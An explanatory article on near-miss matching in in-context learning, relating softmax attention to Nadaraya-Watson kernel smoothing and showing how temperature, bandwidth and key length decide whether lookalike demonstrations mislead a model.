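# Near-miss matching in in-context learning: how attention can retrieve the wrong example and mislead a model

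## What is a near miss, and how could it mislead a language model?

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the text gives a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved case, the most likely continuation is usually the solution, so the model can perform a task its developers never trained it on. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to the task using the examples in its prompt, and its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Each example is called a demonstration and pairs an input with an output, or label. The new input the model must answer is called the test input.

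Companies use the method for routine sorting. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, contains a prompt that assigns customer messages to categories such as "Order Tracking" and "Refund/Exchange", with a few examples to go by. A smaller prompt of the same kind might open with an instruction to sort each message by what the customer wants, and go on like this:

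| Part of the prompt | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | I ordered a blue jacket last week and it is too small. | Refund/Exchange |
| Demonstration | Any news on when my parcel will turn up? | Order Tracking |
| Test input | I ordered a blue jacket last week and it is not here. | ? |

The right label is Order Tracking. But the test input starts with the same ten words as the refund demonstration and has no words in common with the Order Tracking demonstration. The refund demonstration is a near miss, which is an example that resembles the test input on features the model matches on but differs in the feature that decides the right answer. If the model answers Refund/Exchange because it retrieved that demonstration as if it were relevant, the error is near-miss matching.

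The demonstration is correctly labeled, and it would be the most useful one in the prompt for a message about a scarf that is too short. Whether it is a near miss depends on what the model matches on, so no one can tell from the wording alone. For a model that compares messages by intent, the two jacket messages are very different.

Ordinary prompting methods can put near misses in a prompt. Anthropic's guide to classification describes a sorter for insurance support tickets that searches a store of labelled examples and adds the ones most similar to the new ticket to the prompt. This helps when similar tickets have the same label, but otherwise the search selects for near misses. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples varied enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns".

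### How a model finds an earlier example

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and revise it layer by layer. In a step called attention, units called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at the current position, the key encodes what queries can match at a position, and the value holds the information that the position passes on.

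The head multiplies the query vector at the current position with the key vector at each position so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides that sum by a constant to get the position's score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which yields positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

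Suppose that at the end of the sorting prompt a head gives the label Refund/Exchange a score of 3 and the label Order Tracking a score of 2. Exponentiation turns the gap of one into a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, so if no other token competed, the refund label would receive 73% of the weight and the tracking label 27%. A lower score means a smaller share, never none. (Statisticians will recognise a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging known outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the new one.)

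A head can find a label by the content of the message before it, because earlier layers have copied some of that content into the label's vector. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces this process in three models of three to four billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration's sentence into the label token that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare those classes with the class of the test input and copy out the labels that match.

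The best-known attention heads that do this kind of matching are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier match for the current text and makes what followed it more likely to come next. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives the example of a text that mentions "vintage cars". When "vintage" appears again, the head makes "cars" more likely. This takes two layers because "cars" and the second "vintage" share no information at first (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). A head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the vector at "cars" contains information about "vintage". The induction head then matches the second "vintage" to that information.

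Taken literally, the rule would continue "I ordered a blue jacket last week and it is" with "too", and would not involve labels. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that large models also use a looser version, in which the earlier text only has to resemble the current text. For the jacket message, the looser version would make the model more likely to predict the label that followed the most similar earlier message.

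### The hypothesis and what would test it

The claim that near misses mislead language models rests on four premises:

1. Models retrieve material from their context by similarity.
2. The similarity is graded, so partial matches count.
3. The features that enter into it need not be the ones that decide the right answer.
4. What a model retrieves can outweigh the instruction, or the model's own knowledge.

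All four have to hold. For instance, a model that matched only on intent would label the jacket message correctly no matter how heavily it relied on its demonstrations.

An attention pattern alone does not prove that the model's answer depends on it, so evidence for retrieval by similarity has to come from interventions. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten demonstrations of a task in which strings like XHXH take one nonsense label and random letters take another. The model got 91% right. They then took the 1% of heads that scored highest on matching and replaced their output with an average. Accuracy fell to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. When they did the same to random heads, accuracy was 86%.

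However, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that accuracy in twelve models of up to seven billion parameters depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. In the models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads outside that group reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. A model that relied only on a summary of the whole task, rather than looking up one similar example, should be hard to mislead with a single near miss.

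To learn whether the similarity is graded, an experimenter can alter a demonstration in small steps and watch whether its influence declines smoothly or drops all at once. Olsson and colleagues give a first idea of how loose a match can be. They wrote lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, each followed by a digit for the combination, and watched one attention head in a model of 13 billion parameters. After "January bird" the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern but no word in common. It mostly skipped "grey bird", which is a near miss because it shares a word but has the wrong digit. Over a range of such problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions, and the rest went elsewhere.

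Researchers can test which features enter the match by changing one property of a demonstration, keeping the rest, and seeing whether the answer changes. When Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about eighteen. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8%. This is evidence against the hypothesis, at least where the distinction is as easy as sentiment or topic. However, the substitute sentences did not closely resemble the test input, so the swap did not fully test wording against class. These models also never learned some distinctions, such as the third letter of a word or a rule about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand, accuracy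 on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. These results suggest that near misses should do the most harm where the model represents the deciding feature poorly and the superficial ones well.

Testing the last premise requires prompts in which demonstrations conflict with an instruction or with what the model already knows. Results are mixed. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave demonstrations random labels and saw performance drop by only 0 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that the models could already largely do the tasks. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls to 12% or less when every demonstration has the same label, in models of up to eight billion parameters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) concludes that stored knowledge prevails. When Gao and Gao used meaningful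 label words such as "animal" and "food", sometimes swapped, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words had about equal influence. But near misses have correct labels, and experiments with wrong or arbitrary labels mostly provide evidence about the copying effect, the tendency to repeat the label of the demonstration most similar to the test input, whether or not it is right.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the whole hypothesis. They edited the demonstration sentences in a sentiment task, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated each label so that it stayed correct. Every demonstration came with an explicit instruction to judge sentiment. The model then had to classify unedited sentences. With 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% when none were edited and 56.9% when all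 were. Replacing the edited sentences with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, did only mild harm, so disruption of the prompt alone cannot explain the drop.

It took many near misses to do the damage, though. With half of the demonstrations edited, the same model still scored 94.7%. With 28 edited, it scored 72.9%, or 58.1% when those 28 were closest to the test input. Scores for the largest models in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, hardly changed. Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to what the model infers from the examples as a whole. This explanation is compatible with retrieval of individual lookalikes but does not require it.

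### Other errors that look the same

A model could also get the jacket message wrong for reasons unrelated to near misses, such as examples that leave the task ambiguous. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts in which, for example, every sentence labeled 1 was a positive film review and every sentence labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. Sentiment and topic fit those labels equally well, so a model that labels a positive restaurant review 0 because of its topic is still consistent with the examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports consistently higher accuracy when the examples fit only one rule than when they fit several.

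In near-miss matching, the model errs even though the prompt settles the rule, here through its instruction and the order-tracking demonstration. Adding demonstrations that rule out the other reading should therefore fix an error caused by ambiguity, but not near-miss matching as long as the lookalike still scores highest. This test is imperfect because Si and colleagues also found that a model with a strong preference for one feature could stick to it despite instructions and disambiguating examples.

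The error may also come from the model's weights, since training could have taught it to label any message about a jacket as a refund request. The model would then produce the same wrong label through in-weights learning, which means answering from what it learned in training and ignoring the examples in the prompt. Rewording the refund demonstration so that it no longer mentions a jacket distinguishes between the two explanations. If the model still answers Refund/Exchange, the resemblance did not cause the error.

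The model may instead be unable to tell a late parcel from an unwanted one. It would then fail on such messages whatever demonstrations it was given, whereas a failure counts as near-miss matching only if the model can do the task. The AI safety paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) draws a similar distinction between systems that become incompetent in new conditions and systems that competently pursue something other than the intended goal. Misgeneralizing, in the sense relevant to near misses, means competently extending a pattern to a case that the pattern's author did not intend.

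Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example from in-context learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluates it. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before adding the numbers correctly, although the instruction was to give the value once all variables were known.

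All ten demonstrations resemble that problem in form but differ from it in the one respect that matters, so they are all near misses if Gopher matched on form. They also fit the rule that the computer always asks at least once, which only the instruction rules out. Gopher's behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether this is a case of near-miss matching or of ambiguity.

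## In what sense is attention a kernel smoother, and what is its bandwidth?

An attention head outputs a weighted average with the same form as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, the standard kernel smoother, which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed separately in 1964. The estimator averages known outputs, weighting each one according to how far its input is from the new input.

Suppose a flat of 95 square metres sold for 200,000 euros and one of 120 square metres sold for 260,000, and we want to price a flat of 100 square metres. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight of a sale falls along a bell curve as the difference in size grows, and the bandwidth is the width of that curve. A bandwidth of 10 square metres gives an estimate of about 208,000 euros, close to the price of the more similar flat. A bandwidth of 20 gives the larger flat more weight and raises the estimate to about 223,000.

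The side-by-side comparison below uses h for the bandwidth and τ for the attention temperature, which divides the dot products before the softmax. A head computes its scores from the dot product q·k, and ‖q − k‖ is the distance between q and k.

| | Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian kernel | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | inputs kᵢ with outputs vᵢ | key vectors kᵢ with value vectors vᵢ |
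| New case | input q | query vector q |
| Weight before normalising | exp(−‖q − kᵢ‖² / 2h²) | exp(q·kᵢ / τ) |
| Result | weighted sum of the vᵢ, divided by the sum of the weights | the same |

Only the weights differ, and a line of algebra connects them. The squared distance between two vectors expands to

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k.

If both vectors have length one, this rearranges to q·k = 1 − ‖q − k‖²/2. Putting that into the attention weight gives

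exp(q·k / τ) = exp(1/τ) × exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2τ).

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the total. The second is the Gaussian weight with h² = τ. Attention over vectors of length one is therefore a Gaussian kernel smoother whose bandwidth is the square root of its temperature. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) described attention as a kernel smoother, and *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation, including the bandwidth.

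A single attention head is exactly a kernel smoother once its query, key and value vectors are computed. A whole language model is a kernel smoother only by analogy, because earlier layers produce those vectors and later layers process the head's weighted average. The head also averages value vectors rather than labels, though more weight on a label's value vector normally makes that label more likely.

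### Keys of different lengths

Keys in a trained model need not have length one. *Implicit Kernel Attention* (Song, Jung and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, a key's weight is its Gaussian weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the lengths of the query and key. The query's part of that factor cancels, which leaves exp(‖k‖²/2τ). Because this term doesn't depend on the query, attention favours long keys compared with a Gaussian smoother, whatever their relevance.

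The effect can reverse a ranking. Take a temperature of 0.1, a query vector of length one, and a true match whose key also has length one and a dot product of 0.95. A near miss points in a less similar direction, and at length one its dot product would be 0.85. If its key is 20% longer, the dot product rises to 1.02 and the near miss receives twice the weight of the match. A Gaussian smoother with the same vectors would favour the match by about 4.5 to 1. (Length helps only a key that points broadly towards the query vector. For one that points away, a longer key means a lower dot product.)

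Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, likewise conclude that the two sets of weights agree when all vectors have equal length and τ = h², and that otherwise long vectors can dominate. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, interprets the length factor as the prior probability that a source is relevant, before the head compares it with the query. Such a prior may be useful, and Song and colleagues suggest emphasising length in classification, where some inputs matter more than others regardless of the query, and similarity in translation.

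However, a key's length alone is a poor guide to this bias. Adding the same vector to every key changes the keys' lengths but not the attention weights, because all the dot products with a given query change by the same amount. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) recentres the keys this way. How much of a key's weight comes from its length rather than its distance therefore depends on the choice of origin.

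*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, notes that practical implementations often normalise keys to length one, which makes the Gaussian identity exact.

### Two definitions of bandwidth

Standard transformers divide dot products by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. A dot product adds up d terms, so if the entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, its standard deviation is √d, and dividing by √d brings it back to one. This makes the temperature √d, so Santos and colleagues give the bandwidth as its square root, the fourth root of d. Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, gives it as 1/√d. The first formula grows with d while the second shrinks, and for vectors with 128 entries they give 3.4 and 0.09.

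The disagreement comes from vector length. Santos and colleagues assume vectors of length one, which are never more than 2 apart. With a bandwidth of 3.4, the best possible key would then receive only 1.2 times the weight of the worst, and the head could hardly select between keys. Fokoué states no assumption about length, but says that attention becomes more selective as d grows. Dividing by √d makes it less selective unless the dot products grow faster than √d, which requires longer vectors.

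Suppose instead that each entry has a typical size of one, however many entries there are. Vectors with 128 entries then have a length of about 11.3, and a bandwidth of 3.4 is only 0.3 times that length. Shrinking the vectors to length one without changing the attention weights changes the temperature from √d to √d/d, or 1/√d. Fokoué's 1/√d is therefore the temperature for the rescaled vectors, and the square root of that temperature, 0.3, is the bandwidth. In the original units, the same bandwidth is the fourth root of d, or 3.4.

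Neither formula gives the bandwidth of a real head, because training can change the vectors' lengths. The bandwidth can also vary between tokens. When keys have equal length, doubling the length of the query vector doubles every dot product, just as halving the temperature would. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to rewrite general attention so that each query vector has length one and its own temperature. The examples below use vectors of length one.

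### What counts as distance

A head multiplies token vectors by two learned matrices to get its query and key vectors. Together, the matrices determine how much each difference between tokens counts toward the distance between them.

Suppose the vector for a customer message has only two entries. The first is +1 if the message is about a jacket and −1 if not, and the second is +1 for a late parcel and −1 for an unwanted item. In the sorting prompt, the test input is then (1, 1), the refund demonstration is (1, −1) and the order-tracking demonstration is (−1, 1). The two demonstrations are equally far from the test input before any learned matrix acts on them. If the matrices multiply the product of the first entries by a and the product of the second entries by b, the dot product with the test input is a − b for the refund demonstration and b − a for the order-tracking demonstration. When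 a is larger than b, the refund demonstration, which is the near miss, receives more weight at every temperature.

Tsai and colleagues point out that the learned query and key matrices usually differ, so one token can match a second better than the second matches the first. The distance in the identity is therefore between query and key vectors, not between the tokens themselves. Position can also enter the match, so a demonstration's weight may depend on its place in the prompt as well as its content.

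Statisticians face the same choice of distance. Craig and colleagues count two cases as similar only if they share features that help to predict the output. In their simplest version, each feature's weight is the size of its coefficient in a regression. They got substantially better results by fitting many decision trees and counting how often two cases end up in the same leaf, which also accounts for combinations of features. They used these similarities to fit a separate linear model for each new case, and this gave lower prediction error than one linear model for all cases on 11 of 12 data sets. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which averages the closest cases, did worse than the single linear model on six of the 12. That comparison is only suggestive, since the methods differ in more than their distance. *Elliptical Attention* (2024) applies a similar idea to transformers by replacing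 ordinary distance with one that weights some directions more than others.

### Many heads, many distances

Each layer has many heads with their own matrices, so a near miss for one head may be a poor match for another. Fokoué models a layer as an ensemble that averages the heads' estimates, where each head is a Nadaraya-Watson estimator of the same quantity. The expected squared error is then the sum of the squared average bias, a term for the variance of each head, and a term for the covariance between heads. If the heads have equal weights, equal variances and uncorrelated errors, averaging divides the variance of a single head by the number of heads, but if the heads are identical, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Fokoué proves an upper bound on the error that falls as the heads' key matrices become closer to orthogonal, which roughly means that the heads match on different features.

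Averaging does not remove a bias that all heads share. If every head gives wording more weight than intent, the jacket demonstration skews all their outputs in the same direction. Adding a head that matches on intent helps, but adding more heads with the same bias does not.

This is an analogy for real transformers, because their heads do different jobs and their outputs pass through another learned matrix. Fokoué also concludes that splitting a fixed number of dimensions among more heads widens each head's bandwidth, but this too depends on the bandwidth formula 1/√d. If the vectors had length one, the standard temperature would fall as each head's dimension shrank, and the bandwidth would narrow.

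### How many near misses outvote a match

Even a head that ranks the right demonstration first can give most of its weight to near misses. Suppose one true match has a dot product of 0.95 with the query vector, and m near misses each have 0.85. The match has weight exp(0.95/τ) before normalising, and the near misses together have m × exp(0.85/τ). Writing Δ for the gap of 0.10, the near misses outweigh the match when

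m > exp(Δ/τ).

At a temperature of 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.7, so three near misses are enough. This is the same as the ratio between the two labels in the sorting example. At a temperature of 0.02, the right-hand side is 148.4, so 149 near misses are needed.

| Temperature | Bandwidth | Near misses needed to outvote one match | Match's share against 10 near misses | Match's share against 1,000 |
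|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 3 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 8 | 42% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 149 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 22,027 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The match lies 0.32 from the query vector, and the near misses lie 0.55 away. At a temperature of 0.1, these distances are 1 and 1.7 bandwidths, a difference too small to offset the greater number of near misses. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also notes that attention weight depends on both similarity and the number of similar observations.

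The calculation assumes that the near misses all favour the same wrong answer. If half of them had the label Refund/Exchange and half had a third label, each wrong label would get only half of their weight. The calculation also assumes a single match. With r matches, it takes more than r × exp(Δ/τ) near misses to outweigh them, so a longer prompt with the same mix of demonstrations does not change the balance.

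### Why longer contexts need sharper attention

At any fixed temperature, if near misses multiply while the number of matches stays the same, the near misses eventually receive more total weight than the matches. For one match to outweigh m near misses combined, the temperature must stay below Δ/ln m, where Δ is the score gap between the match and each near miss. Unrelated text also draws weight away from the match, because softmax gives every token some weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that at a fixed temperature, softmax weights shrink in proportion to 1/n in a context of n tokens, and that the score gap needed to keep a fixed share of the weight on the relevant tokens grows with the logarithm of n. Researchers call this effect dispersion, or attention fading.

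Several methods therefore lower the temperature as the context grows. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes the main ones. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by s × ln n, where the model learns s separately for each head. In the worked example, this changes the outvoting threshold from exp(Δ/τ) to n raised to the power sΔ. If s is at least 10, the threshold grows at least as fast as the context, so a context full of near misses could not outvote the match. Selective Attention instead computes a temperature from each query.

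*SharpDraft* (2026) applies temperature scaling to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The larger model accepts fewer of the drafted tokens as the text gets longer. The method lengthens the query vectors to keep the best keys' share of the attention weight steady, and it treats the number of keys separately from the gap between the best keys and the rest.

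The proposed rules differ in how fast attention should sharpen as n grows. Some theories imply that the inverse temperature, 1/τ, should grow with the square root of ln n, while Scalable-Softmax makes it grow with ln n and YaRN makes it grow with the square of ln n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate depends on how the scores are distributed. For each gap t, they count the keys whose score is within t of the highest and divide the logarithm of that count by t. The largest value over all gaps is the critical inverse temperature. Far below it, the head cannot separate the best key from its closest competitors, and far above it, nearly all the weight goes to the best key. This generalises the outvoting condition to keys at many distances.

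The formula also shows that a few near misses can matter more than a large amount of unrelated text. Suppose 20 near misses trail the match by 0.10 and 100,000 unrelated tokens trail it by 0.60. The near misses alone require an inverse temperature of about 30, while the unrelated tokens alone require only about 19. A head sharp enough to give the unrelated text little weight could still give the near misses more total weight than the match.

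Hayase and Karakida checked the theory on two models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts two and four times its training length of 8,192 tokens, and it predicted text best when the inverse temperature grew as ln n raised to a power of 2 to 2.5. In a model with 124 million parameters that learned a temperature for each position, the inverse temperature grew as ln n raised to a power of about 0.4. From the attention scores alone, the theory gave powers of 1.7 to 2.3 for the first model and 0.5 to 0.7 for the second. It correctly placed the first model above the logarithmic rule's power of 1 and the second below it, but it cannot predict the scores themselves from a model's design or training.

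### When attention is too sharp

Lowering the temperature never changes which key ranks first. It helps in the worked example because the true match has the highest dot product. If the near miss has 0.95 and the true matches have 0.85, lowering the temperature shifts weight toward the near miss instead. At a temperature of 0.1, three true matches together outweigh the near miss. At 0.02 it takes 149, more than most prompts of this kind contain, so the head in effect copies the single nearest example.

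In the sorting prompt, the bandwidth would determine whether adding demonstrations helps. If a head ranks the refund demonstration first because of its wording, a few more order-tracking demonstrations could correct the head if its bandwidth is wide. They would barely affect a narrow head, because a single near miss can outweigh many good matches there. A wide bandwidth also carries a risk, since many near misses can together outweigh a better match. If the head ranks the examples wrongly, changing how it measures distance is the more reliable remedy.

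Bruno and colleagues prove that both extremes occur when the keys are random points on a sphere. The bandwidth sets the radius of a window around the query vector, and the outcome depends on how many keys fall inside it as the context grows. If their number grows without limit, the output becomes an average over the neighbourhood, and no single key has a noticeable share of the weight. If the expected number falls to zero, the nearest key's share approaches 100%. Between these extremes, a handful of the nearest keys share the weight.

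Staying in between requires the inverse temperature to grow as a power of n, which is faster than any of the logarithmic rules. This is because additional random keys also land closer to the query vector, which narrows the gaps. The power depends on the number of independent directions in which the keys vary. With four directions, a context 100 times as long needs an inverse temperature 10 times as high, and with more directions the increase is smaller.

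### Kernels that give zero weight

Softmax gives every key some weight, so enough near misses can always together outweigh a match. Statisticians also use kernels that drop to exactly zero beyond some distance. The Epanechnikov kernel gives a case at distance u the weight 1 − u²/h² if u is less than h, and zero otherwise.

Santos and colleagues prove that sparse attention methods, which engineers had developed separately, correspond to kernels of this kind. One of them, sparsemax, divides the dot products by the temperature, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining weights sum to one. For vectors of length one, this is Epanechnikov smoothing with a radius that adapts to the keys. Raising the Epanechnikov weight to the power r gives smoother kernels, which correspond to a family of attention methods called entmax. As r grows, the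 kernels approach the Gaussian kernel and the attention methods approach softmax. Keeping only the k highest-scoring keys and applying softmax to them corresponds to a Gaussian kernel cut off at the k-th nearest neighbour.

In the worked example, sparsemax at a temperature of 0.1 gives the match all the weight, however many near misses there are, because the radius shrinks until it just excludes them. At 0.2 the near misses receive some weight, but their total is always less than the match's. Under softmax at 0.2, two near misses together would receive more weight than the match. Sparsemax therefore protects against large numbers of near misses but not against a wrong ranking. If a near miss ranks first by the same gap at a temperature of 0.1, the true matches receive no weight.

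Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that uses the same normalised vectors as queries and keys, so its attention is a Nadaraya-Watson estimator by design. On simple children's stories, models with one and eight layers predicted text better with adaptive-radius kernels than with softmax, but the advantage nearly disappeared at 12 layers. On a benchmark that requires a model to infer the rules of an artificial language from examples in its context, softmax reached 93.9% accuracy and sparsemax 94.2% after 1,000 training examples, and both reached 95.4% after 40,000.

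The differences were much larger on a recall task with contexts longer than any in training. The models trained on key-value pairs in sequences of up to 64 tokens, then had to look up values in longer ones. At 16 times the training length, the Epanechnikov version answered 86% of test sequences entirely correctly, compared with 68% for softmax restricted to the 32 nearest keys. At 64 times, the figures were 31% and 5%. Giving the 32 nearest keys equal weight failed even at the training length, with 4% correct, so weights must still reflect distance after distant keys are cut off.

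These models all had fewer than a billion parameters. The recall task contained near misses of a sort, because each key was a pair of numbers from a set of 256 and a stored key could share just one number with the requested key. Longer sequences contain more such keys, but the accuracy figures do not separate errors they caused from other errors.

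## What sets the bandwidth, and what goes wrong when it does not fit the task?

The best bandwidth for a kernel smoother depends on the task. A wider bandwidth includes less similar cases, whose outputs may not apply to the new case. It also averages over more cases, so random errors in their outputs cancel out better. Training sets a head's bandwidth, so the bandwidth suits the tasks the model trained on and may not suit the task in the prompt.

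### Bias and noise

Write each known output as yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f gives the true answer and εᵢ is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The smoother predicts Σwᵢyᵢ at a new input x, with weights that sum to one. Its error is

Σwᵢyᵢ − f(x) = Σwᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f(x)) + Σwᵢεᵢ.

The sum containing f is the bias. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the fastest rate at which the true answer changes with the input. Then f(xᵢ) and f(x) differ by at most L‖xᵢ − x‖, so the bias is at most L·Σwᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖, which is L times the weighted average distance to the known cases. The noise sum has mean zero and variance σ²Σwᵢ². The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance.

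The effective number of neighbours is 1/Σwᵢ². It equals m when m cases share the weight equally and 1 when a single case has all the weight. The noise variance is σ² divided by this number.

In the earlier example, flats of 95 and 120 square metres sold for known prices, and the smoother estimated the price of a 100-square-metre flat. Suppose that the true price changes by at most 3,000 euros per square metre and that individual sale prices vary around it with a standard deviation of 30,000 euros.

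| Bandwidth | Effective number of neighbours | Largest possible bias | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | 1.3 | 21,000 euros | 26,000 euros |
| 20 m² | 1.9 | 32,000 euros | 22,000 euros |

Adding the squares and taking the root gives a worst-case error of about 34,000 euros for the narrow bandwidth and 39,000 for the wide one. If sales deviated by 60,000 euros instead, the wide bandwidth would have the smaller error, at 54,000 euros compared with 57,000 for the narrow one.

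A rough calculation gives the best bandwidth h for n demonstrations that vary in k independent directions. The number of demonstrations within reach grows as n·hᵏ, so the noise variance is about σ²/(n·hᵏ), while the bias is at most about L·h. The sum L²h² + σ²/(n·hᵏ) is smallest when h is proportional to

(σ² / nL²)^(1/(k+2)).

The bandwidth should therefore be wider when there is more noise, and narrower when the answer changes quickly or the prompt contains more demonstrations. With four directions, the best bandwidth halves when the prompt is 64 times as long. Four times as many demonstrations then lie within the bandwidth, so the best smoother for a long prompt still averages over many neighbours.

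### What training does to a single head

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, prove that training can adjust an attention head in this way. Each of their training prompts contains n inputs with noisy labels, followed by a test input. Every prompt uses a new function f, so the head cannot memorise the answers and can only learn what the functions have in common. It predicts

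Σ yᵢ exp(xᵢᵀMx) / Σ exp(xᵢᵀMx),

where the matrix M combines the query and key matrices. The training loss is the squared difference between this prediction and f(x), averaged over functions, inputs and noise.

Their main theorem covers functions with slopes of up to L that are either a straight line or two straight lines joined at a kink. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, every M that minimises the loss is w times the identity matrix, where the number w is the inverse temperature. The bandwidth is therefore 1/√w.

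For kinked functions of d input entries, the inverse temperature w grows at least as fast as (nL²/σ²)^(1/(d+2)) and at most as fast as the square of that. At these rates, tasks in five dimensions that are ten times as steep need a w 1.9 to 3.7 times as high, which makes the bandwidth narrower by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9.

In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, the learned M grew larger when the tasks were steeper or the prompts longer, and grew more slowly when the labels were noisier. Cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover, gave the same pattern. Attention without the softmax cannot adapt like this, because scaling M multiplies all the attention weights by the same factor.

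The learned bandwidth can then be wrong for a new task. Collins and colleagues prove that if a head is trained on kinked functions with slopes up to L and then tested on steeper ones, with slopes up to L′, its error grows at least as the square of L′, because it averages over too wide an area. If the new functions are flatter, the error stays above a bound that does not depend on L′, because the head averages over too few demonstrations to remove the noise.

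These bounds leave out constant factors, so they do not show how large a mismatch has to be before it matters. In the experiments, heads trained on functions ten times too flat or too steep did badly on the test functions. But heads trained on straight lines, kinked functions or cosines did about equally well on all three, as long as the steepness was the same.

Training can also change which differences between inputs count toward distance. Another theorem assumes that the labels are linear functions of a few directions in the input, and that these directions are the same in every task. The best M then ignores all other directions, even if most of the variation in the inputs lies along them. The proof requires either noiseless labels or prompts with only two demonstrations. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, two relevant directions and 50 slightly noisy demonstrations, heads learned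 an approximate projection onto the relevant directions for curved functions too.

In the sorting prompt, a head like this would ignore the jacket if garments never affected the label in any training task. But a language model also learns from text in which the garment determines the label, such as a list that sorts orders by product. The theorem gives no reason to expect the model to drop the direction that represents the garment, so it could still match examples on spurious features.

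The model in these theorems has one head in one layer, takes its inputs directly and is trained only on regression prompts. Collins and colleagues list the single layer and the gap between their setting and next-token training as limitations.

### Smoothing across a sharp boundary

The label of a customer message jumps from Refund/Exchange to Order Tracking at some boundary, so no finite L describes the task there. Near misses lie just across such boundaries, because they are close to the test input by the head's measure of distance but have a different label. A head trained mostly on slowly varying tasks would have a wide bandwidth, so it would average the labels from both sides of the boundary.

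How much harm this does depends on where the demonstrations are. Suppose they lie densely along a line, with refunds on one side of a boundary and order tracking on the other, and the test input is slightly on the tracking side. If both sides are equally dense, a Gaussian smoother still gives order tracking more than half the weight, and the averaging only makes the result less decisive. If refund demonstrations are three times as dense, they outweigh the tracking demonstrations for every test input on the tracking side within 0.67 bandwidths of the boundary. If they are ten times as dense, this distance grows to 1.3 bandwidths. Halving the bandwidth halves these distances.

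Collins and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the label is constant within small cells and jumps between them. The best head then attends only to the nearest demonstration. Most tasks fall between this case and one in which the label slopes smoothly, and one bandwidth may not suit every part of a task. Statisticians therefore use methods that choose a different bandwidth for each region, as *A new approach to locally adaptive polynomial regression* (2024) describes.

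A real attention head could do something similar by lengthening its query vector, which narrows the bandwidth. The head in the theorem cannot do this, because its inputs all have length one and M treats every direction alike. Whether language models learn to lengthen the query vector near a boundary is an empirical question.

### Heads that learn to copy the nearest neighbour

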